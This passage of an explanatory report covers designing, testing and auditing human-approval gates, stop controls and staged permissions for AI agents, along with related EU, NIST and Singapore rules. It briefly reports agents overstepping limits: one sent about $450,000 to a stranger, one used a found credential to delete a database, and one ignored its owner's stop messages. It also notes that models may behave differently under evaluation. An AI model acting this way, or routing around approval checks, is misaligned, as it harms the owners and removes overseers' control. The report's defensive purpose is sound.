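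Luitel proposes that the provider turn the user's instruction into limits, show them to the user for approval and sign them. The retailer would then check the limits at checkout and refuse any sale that breaks them. This places the gate at the point of payment, but only if retailers take part and the provider translates the instruction correctly. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already creates records that can show what the user approved. Luitel reports no test of his full design.

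Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, but it only helps if somebody looks before the delay ends. Suppose the owner checks an archive once a week and a deletion is equally likely at any point in between. With a 48-hour delay like Railway's, the owner would discover the deletion in time in about 29% of cases. With a 30-day delay, the owner would always discover it in time. The delay also has to apply to every way of deleting data, which Railway's originally didn't, and it doesn't protect against an agent that can empty the trash.

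Spending and rate limits cap the damage from any single failure. Hua and colleagues describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. A limit of $1,000 per payment would have stopped the transfer regardless of the agent's reasoning. But 50 payments of $100, totaling $5,000, would pass under the same limit, so a daily or monthly limit is also necessary.

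If an agent could delete only ten messages an hour, it would need 25 days to clear a 6,000-message inbox. The limit has to count messages rather than tool calls. In the PocketOS case, a single request deleted the whole database, so a limit on requests would have made no difference.

### Stopping an agent from outside its conversation

Yue's messages didn't stop her agent. A stop control should work whether or not the model receives or follows such messages. For example, the executor could check a switch before each action, without involving the model.

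One question in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* is whether revoking a task stops calls that are pending or in progress, or only those that start later. Suppose the owner presses stop after the executor has moved 12 of the 40 newsletters. If the executor checks the switch before each message, the other 28 stay in the inbox, but if it checks only at the start of a batch, it moves all 40. The same question applies to access tokens. At B2Trader, tokens keep working until they expire, even after the owner withdraws consent.

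None of the experiments described so far tests this kind of stop control on a live account. The argument for one is that it needs no cooperation from the agent, and a team can easily test it by pressing stop halfway through a batch of dummy messages and counting how many remain. Yue eventually ran to the Mac mini that hosted her agent. Switching off a computer is one such control, but it can't halt a job that the agent has already handed to another server. Somebody has to cancel that job or revoke the credential at the service.

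## Moving an agent to live accounts without losing the safeguard

An approval gate has to work before an agent takes its first action on a live account, and someone has to check it again whenever the agent is given more access. A team should therefore require separate approval for each addition, even connecting a second mailbox.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow and can change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

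Test results can also stop applying when an agent's situation changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies. If an agent asked for confirmation before all 300 deletions in a test inbox, that result is still valid after the move to a live inbox, but it may not apply there because the live inbox is larger and the agent's credential is broader. In Shajari's design, software can withdraw some of an agent's authority when the evidence for it no longer applies, even if the agent itself hasn't changed. For example, a trading agent might lose permission to trade on its own during a severe market disruption and go back to making recommendations.

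### One email agent in four stages

Suppose the owner of a live inbox with 6,000 messages wants an agent to clear out old newsletters. The agent could gain authority in four stages. The numbers are illustrative, and an owner with more at stake would set stricter ones.

| Stage | What the agent can do | Evidence needed to advance | What sends it back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read and sort messages | It gets through the whole inbox, and the service refuses a test request to move a message | A broader credential turns up within its reach |
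| Proposals | List messages for removal, still with a read-only credential | The owner corrects few proposals and catches wrong ones that somebody planted | Corrections rise, or the team changes the model |
| Small batches | Move up to 40 messages at a time to the trash after approval | 300 moved messages all match an approval, the owner has restored a batch, and the gate passes its live tests | One message moves without approval, or a gate test fails |
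| Wider authority | Handle larger batches, more kinds of mail or limited standing approvals | A new approval for each extension, after repeating the checks for small batches | Any of the failures above, or an untested change to the harness or tools |

A failure in the read-only stage sends the agent back to a test account.

A bad proposal does no damage in the first two stages because the agent cannot change the mailbox. But a read-only test also can't show whether the agent would ask before acting. The owner learns that only from the small batches, which is why the messages in them should be easy to restore from the trash. This job never requires permanent deletion, so the owner can withhold that permission at every stage.

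*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) sets out a similar progression for agents that run computer networks. In that progression, an agent with limited permission to make changes has to provide the exact change it proposes, the preconditions, an estimate of the risk and evidence that somebody can roll the change back. For the mailbox, that evidence could be a batch that the owner has restored, with every message back in its original folder.

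Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a numerical rule for advancing. They divide an agent's work into windows of equal size and calculate how often a person had to correct it:

correction rate = outputs corrected in the window ÷ all outputs in the window

An agent can advance in one skill if its rate is below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier. A person must then authorise the promotion. If software that scores quality is available, enough outputs must also pass its check.

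Suppose each window contains 50 proposals, and the owner corrects 8, 5, 4 and 2 of them in four successive windows. The correction rate falls from 16% to 4%, so with a ceiling of 5% the agent qualifies. Taken literally, the rule means that an agent that needed no corrections in any window would never qualify, because its correction rate could not fall below zero, so a team using the rule would need an exception for that case.

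The rate could also be falling because the owner has stopped reading. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend testing the owner with planted errors. For example, a colleague could add ten wrong proposals to the list, such as a letter from the bank labelled as a newsletter. If the owner catches only two of the ten, the two corrections in the last window suggest that about ten of its 50 proposals were wrong, an error rate closer to 20% than 4%.

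There is little experimental evidence that stages like these prevent harm. Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, tested their system on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one language model scoring the quality of another's text. This does not test whether the promotion rule keeps unsafe agents from advancing. Shajari's tests used scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. *PegasusAI Studio* describes a working system whose developers want evidence that an agent can reliably resubmit a repaired workflow without human correction before they let it do so unattended.

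### Going back a stage

A person should approve each promotion, but software should demote agents automatically. A mistaken demotion only wastes some of the owner's time, whereas the owner could lose data after a mistaken promotion. *Soei* (2026) proposes this arrangement for programming agents. Its software would demote an agent when repeated tests or evidence from production show that a measurement has passed its limit, for example after a model upgrade.

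*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) assesses what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do, which makes it easier to return to closer supervision. In one of its examples, an agent can carry out a whole data-repair workflow but works under supervision because a badly chosen job could corrupt other data. The organisation can tighten that supervision without reassessing the agent's abilities.

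Demotion also has to stop actions that somebody has already approved. Suppose the owner approves a batch of 40 messages at 9:00, a gate test fails at 9:03, and the executor reaches the batch at 9:05. The approval is five minutes old and the list hasn't changed, so the executor would normally go ahead. Shajari's design gives each state of an agent's authority a version number and records it with the approval. The demotion changes the number, so the executor rejects the old approval.

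### Carrying the approval settings over

A team that re-enters approval settings by hand on the live system will sooner or later leave one out. It is safer to keep them in a single file under version control, which records who changed what and when, and to deploy that file to both environments:

1. Someone proposes a change to the file, and a second person reviews it.
2. The deployment software installs the reviewed version in the test environment and then in the live one.
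3. Before a release, a program checks that every action on the list of destructive actions has a gate. If one is missing, or if the program cannot read the settings, the release stops.
4. After the release, the program regularly compares the settings of the running system with the file and reports any difference.

The program has to read the settings in effect, because the harness may combine the team's file with users' own rules, saved approvals and the product's defaults. An "ask before deleting" rule in the team's file is no use if a user's "always allow" takes priority. Stating each requirement explicitly also helps, since a software update can change a default.

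Emergencies need a separate procedure. An engineer may have a good reason to loosen a setting before anyone can review the change, and if the system makes this impossible, people are more likely to bypass it. The engineer could record a temporary exception that expires after a few hours, when the software restores the reviewed setting. If the team wants to keep the looser setting, they have to propose it and have it reviewed like any other change.

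The agent must not be able to edit the file or approve changes to it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to stop agents from changing their own privileges and to have designers or operators decide when an action needs approval.

Copying everything from test to live would be a mistake too, because some settings have to differ:

| Setting | Test and live | Reason |
|---|---|---|
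| Actions that need approval | Same | Otherwise the test covers a different safeguard |
| Expiry times, and blocking when nobody answers | Same | A looser live setting would go untested |
| Written rules, and the method for pinning them | Same | Small changes in wording can affect behaviour |
| Model, summarising model and tools | Same | Each can affect whether the agent asks |
| Storage for pending approvals | Same type, separate data | A restart should have the same effect in both |
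| Credentials | Different | A test agent should have no access to live data |
| Account and environment identifiers | Different | An approval for one account must not work on another |
| Approver | Different | A script may answer in a test, but a person has to answer on the live account |

A team could allow smaller batches on the live account than in the test, since that can only reduce the damage. Larger batches would be a scope extension.

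Comparing the settings with the reviewed file shows where they differ, but not whether the file is correct or the gate works, so the team also has to test the gate.

### Testing the gate under live conditions

The best test data is a copy of the live inbox on a separate account with its own credential. It triggers about as many compactions as the original and contains the same confusing cases, such as two customers with similar names. If the mail is too private to copy, the team can generate 6,000 messages of similar length, although these will probably contain fewer unexpected cases.

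Lowering the compaction threshold is an easier way to force compaction. The 50,000-token test inbox in the earlier example never reached the threshold of 160,000 tokens, but with a threshold of 20,000 the harness would compact twice. Matching the live inbox's 18 compactions would require a threshold of about 2,700 tokens, which leaves room for only five messages. Rules also tend to survive better when the history is short, so this test makes the agent look safer than it would be in live use. Testers can use it to find out that the harness doesn't pin a rule, but not to estimate how often the rule would survive on the live account.

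For the restart test, the team stops the server at three points: while a request is waiting, after the approver refuses it, and after the approver agrees but before the action runs. After the restart, the waiting request should either reappear or lapse, with the message still in the inbox. A refusal has to remain in force. An approved action should run at most once, and only if the approval is still valid.

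In the absent-approver test, the agent requests approval in the evening, nobody answers, and the team checks the next morning that the message is still there. The team should repeat the test with a scheduled job, because scheduled jobs often follow different approval settings. It should also check that somebody learned about the blocked request.

These tests can run on a copy, but the team also needs to run one on the live account. The team places a harmless message there with a recognisable subject, such as "Gate test 17", and sends a request to move it to the trash. The request uses the agent's own credential and the same route as the agent's calls, but carries no approval. The gate must hold the request and notify the approver, and the message must stay where it is. If the gate fails, the tester restores the message from the trash and no real mail is lost. Because the message exists only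 in the live account, the test also confirms that the request reached the live system rather than a copy.

The tester sends the deletion request directly instead of through the agent, because an agent that follows its written rule would ask in the chat first, and the gate would have nothing to block. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that models may behave differently during an evaluation, which is another reason to test the software without relying on the model. A separate run can check how the agent and the gate work together by forcing compaction and then asking the agent to clear a folder that contains the message.

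The team should repeat the direct test for every route to the mailbox, including terminal commands, sub-agents and scheduled jobs, because a gate on the delete tool may not cover them.

These tests should run after each release and also on a schedule, because a setting can change between releases. If a gate fails at a random moment, a weekly test finds the failure after 3.5 days on average. If the agent takes 20 actions a day that need approval, about 70 would go through without it in that time. A daily test would reduce that number to about 10.

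### Measuring coverage from the service's records

Between tests, the team can monitor how many of the agent's actions had approval. A consequential action is one that needs approval under the team's rules, whether or not anybody asked:

coverage = approved consequential actions ÷ all consequential actions

Coverage is the share of the agent's actions that match a stored approval. The total number of actions comes from the log of the service where they took effect, in this case the email provider. Suppose the provider's log shows that the agent moved 1,200 messages to the trash in a month, and 1,176 of those actions match a stored approval. Coverage is 98%, and the team has 24 messages to investigate.

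The agent's own report cannot replace these records. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends independent monitoring that checks agents' reports against system logs. It also advises organisations to deny agents write access to logs and to hold any request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it.

Measuring approval coverage by tool calls instead of messages can be badly misleading. Suppose an agent makes 99 approved calls that each move one message, then one unapproved call that moves 6,000. Approval covers 99% of the calls but only 99 of the 6,099 messages, or about 1.6%.

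The agent should have its own credential, so that the log distinguishes its deletions from the owner's. That isn't enough if the agent can find another credential, as happened at PocketOS. A more cautious team would list every deletion in the account and take off only those the owner confirms making personally.

Standing approvals need to be counted separately from individual approvals. Otherwise, a team could raise coverage to 100% by approving everything in advance. The team could report, for example, that a person approved 70% of the messages individually and that standing approvals covered another 28%.

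Coverage also differs from persistence as defined earlier, because it leaves out attempts that the gate blocked or a person refused, which never reach the service's log. In a month without consequential actions, coverage can't be calculated, so only the live gate test can show whether the safeguard still works. Even 100% coverage doesn't mean that anyone read the requests, so the team still has to plant wrong proposals occasionally.

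### Auditing many deployments

An organisation with hundreds of agents may be able to compare all their settings automatically, but some checks take a person's time, such as sending a test deletion through every route. It can carry out those checks on a random sample. Suppose that 2% of deployments lack a working gate and the auditors test 100 of them:

P(at least one found) = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

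The audit has about an 87% chance of finding at least one deployment without a gate. A sample of 149 would raise that chance to 95%. These figures assume a very large number of deployments. If there are 1,000 deployments and 20 lack the gate, a sample of 100 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20.

If only 0.5% of deployments lack the gate, a sample of 100 will include one about 39% of the time. A sample of that size with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, by the same rule of three that applies to clean test records.

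The auditors have to draw the sample from a complete list of deployments. An agent that an employee connected without telling anyone cannot appear in the sample, and it may be more likely than most to lack a gate. If the audit finds a missing gate, the auditors should check all the other deployments for the same cause, because a faulty template or software update could have affected many of them.

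### Binding duties on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people responsible must be able to override or reverse the system's output, stop the system in a safe state, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on its output.

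The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must confirm an identification before the organisation using the system acts on it, though the law can exempt some uses in policing and migration. An emergency stop with no approval prompts might therefore satisfy part of the article without being a confirmation safeguard.

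These duties are binding but don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act through its Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new application dates, which are later than those in the original Act:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services
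- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates

An agent that clears out newsletters probably isn't high-risk under these rules, but one that rejects job applicants by email might be.

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to check oversight again after a change of scope. A provider that gives an agent more autonomy would find it hard to show that oversight still matches without another check, though that is an inference from the wording. The Act deals with substantial modifications in other articles, so Article 14 alone doesn't settle whether a new check is required.

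High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply must meet the new requirements only if their design changes substantially. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the Regulation does not clearly define a substantial change. It is therefore uncertain whether connecting an existing agent to more accounts would count as one.

The US standards agency NIST comes closer to explicitly requiring another check. Its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls that federal agencies apply according to how much harm a failure could cause. For example, the US Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2023) marks each requirement as applying to low-, moderate- or high-impact systems. Private companies generally don't have to follow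 the catalogue unless a contract or another rule requires it.

Two of its controls are directly relevant to approval settings. Under CM-3, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an organisation must decide which types of change it will control, review those changes for their effect on security and privacy, and keep records. The description in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* includes configuration settings and unauthorised changes. An organisation could follow CM-3 and still overlook approval settings if it never lists them among the changes it controls.

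The second control, CM-4(2), applies to moderate- and high-impact systems. It requires organisations to verify after system changes that the affected controls work as intended (STIG Viewer, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*). If a federal system's security controls include an approval gate, the organisation must therefore check the gate again after a change that affects it. But the accompanying discussion refers to installing changed code, so on a narrow reading, giving an agent a broader credential without changing any code might not trigger the requirement.

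A related control, CM-4(1), requires analysis in a separate test environment before a change goes live. According to Open Security Architecture, it belongs only to the high-impact baseline. A moderate-impact system can therefore meet its baseline without a separate test environment, as long as someone verifies the controls after the change.

### Guidance on agents in 2026

NIST is adapting its SP 800-53 control catalogue to AI, including systems with one or several agents. As of 20 October 2026, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no published guidance for agents. NIST had just renamed the project from "Securing AI Systems" to comply with an executive order. In January, NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027 (*Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, 2026).

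The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advises deploying agents in phases, increasing their access gradually, and evaluating them continuously to decide when to extend their scope or remove access. It also recommends regularly assessing whether agents can bypass safeguards, including human approval. For now, the agencies would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out giving one unrestricted access to an inbox containing bank letters.

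Singapore's framework for agents is also guidance. The government launched it in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and updated it on 20 May (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). It advises organisations to test before deployment that controls are effective, and then to release agents gradually, with limits on users or features at first (Stephenson Harwood, *Launch of new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). It also encourages them to require human approval at significant checkpoints and to combine human audits with automated monitoring (Rajah & Tann, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*). A company that follows this advice would test its approval gate before the first release, but it would still have to decide which later extensions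 call for another test.
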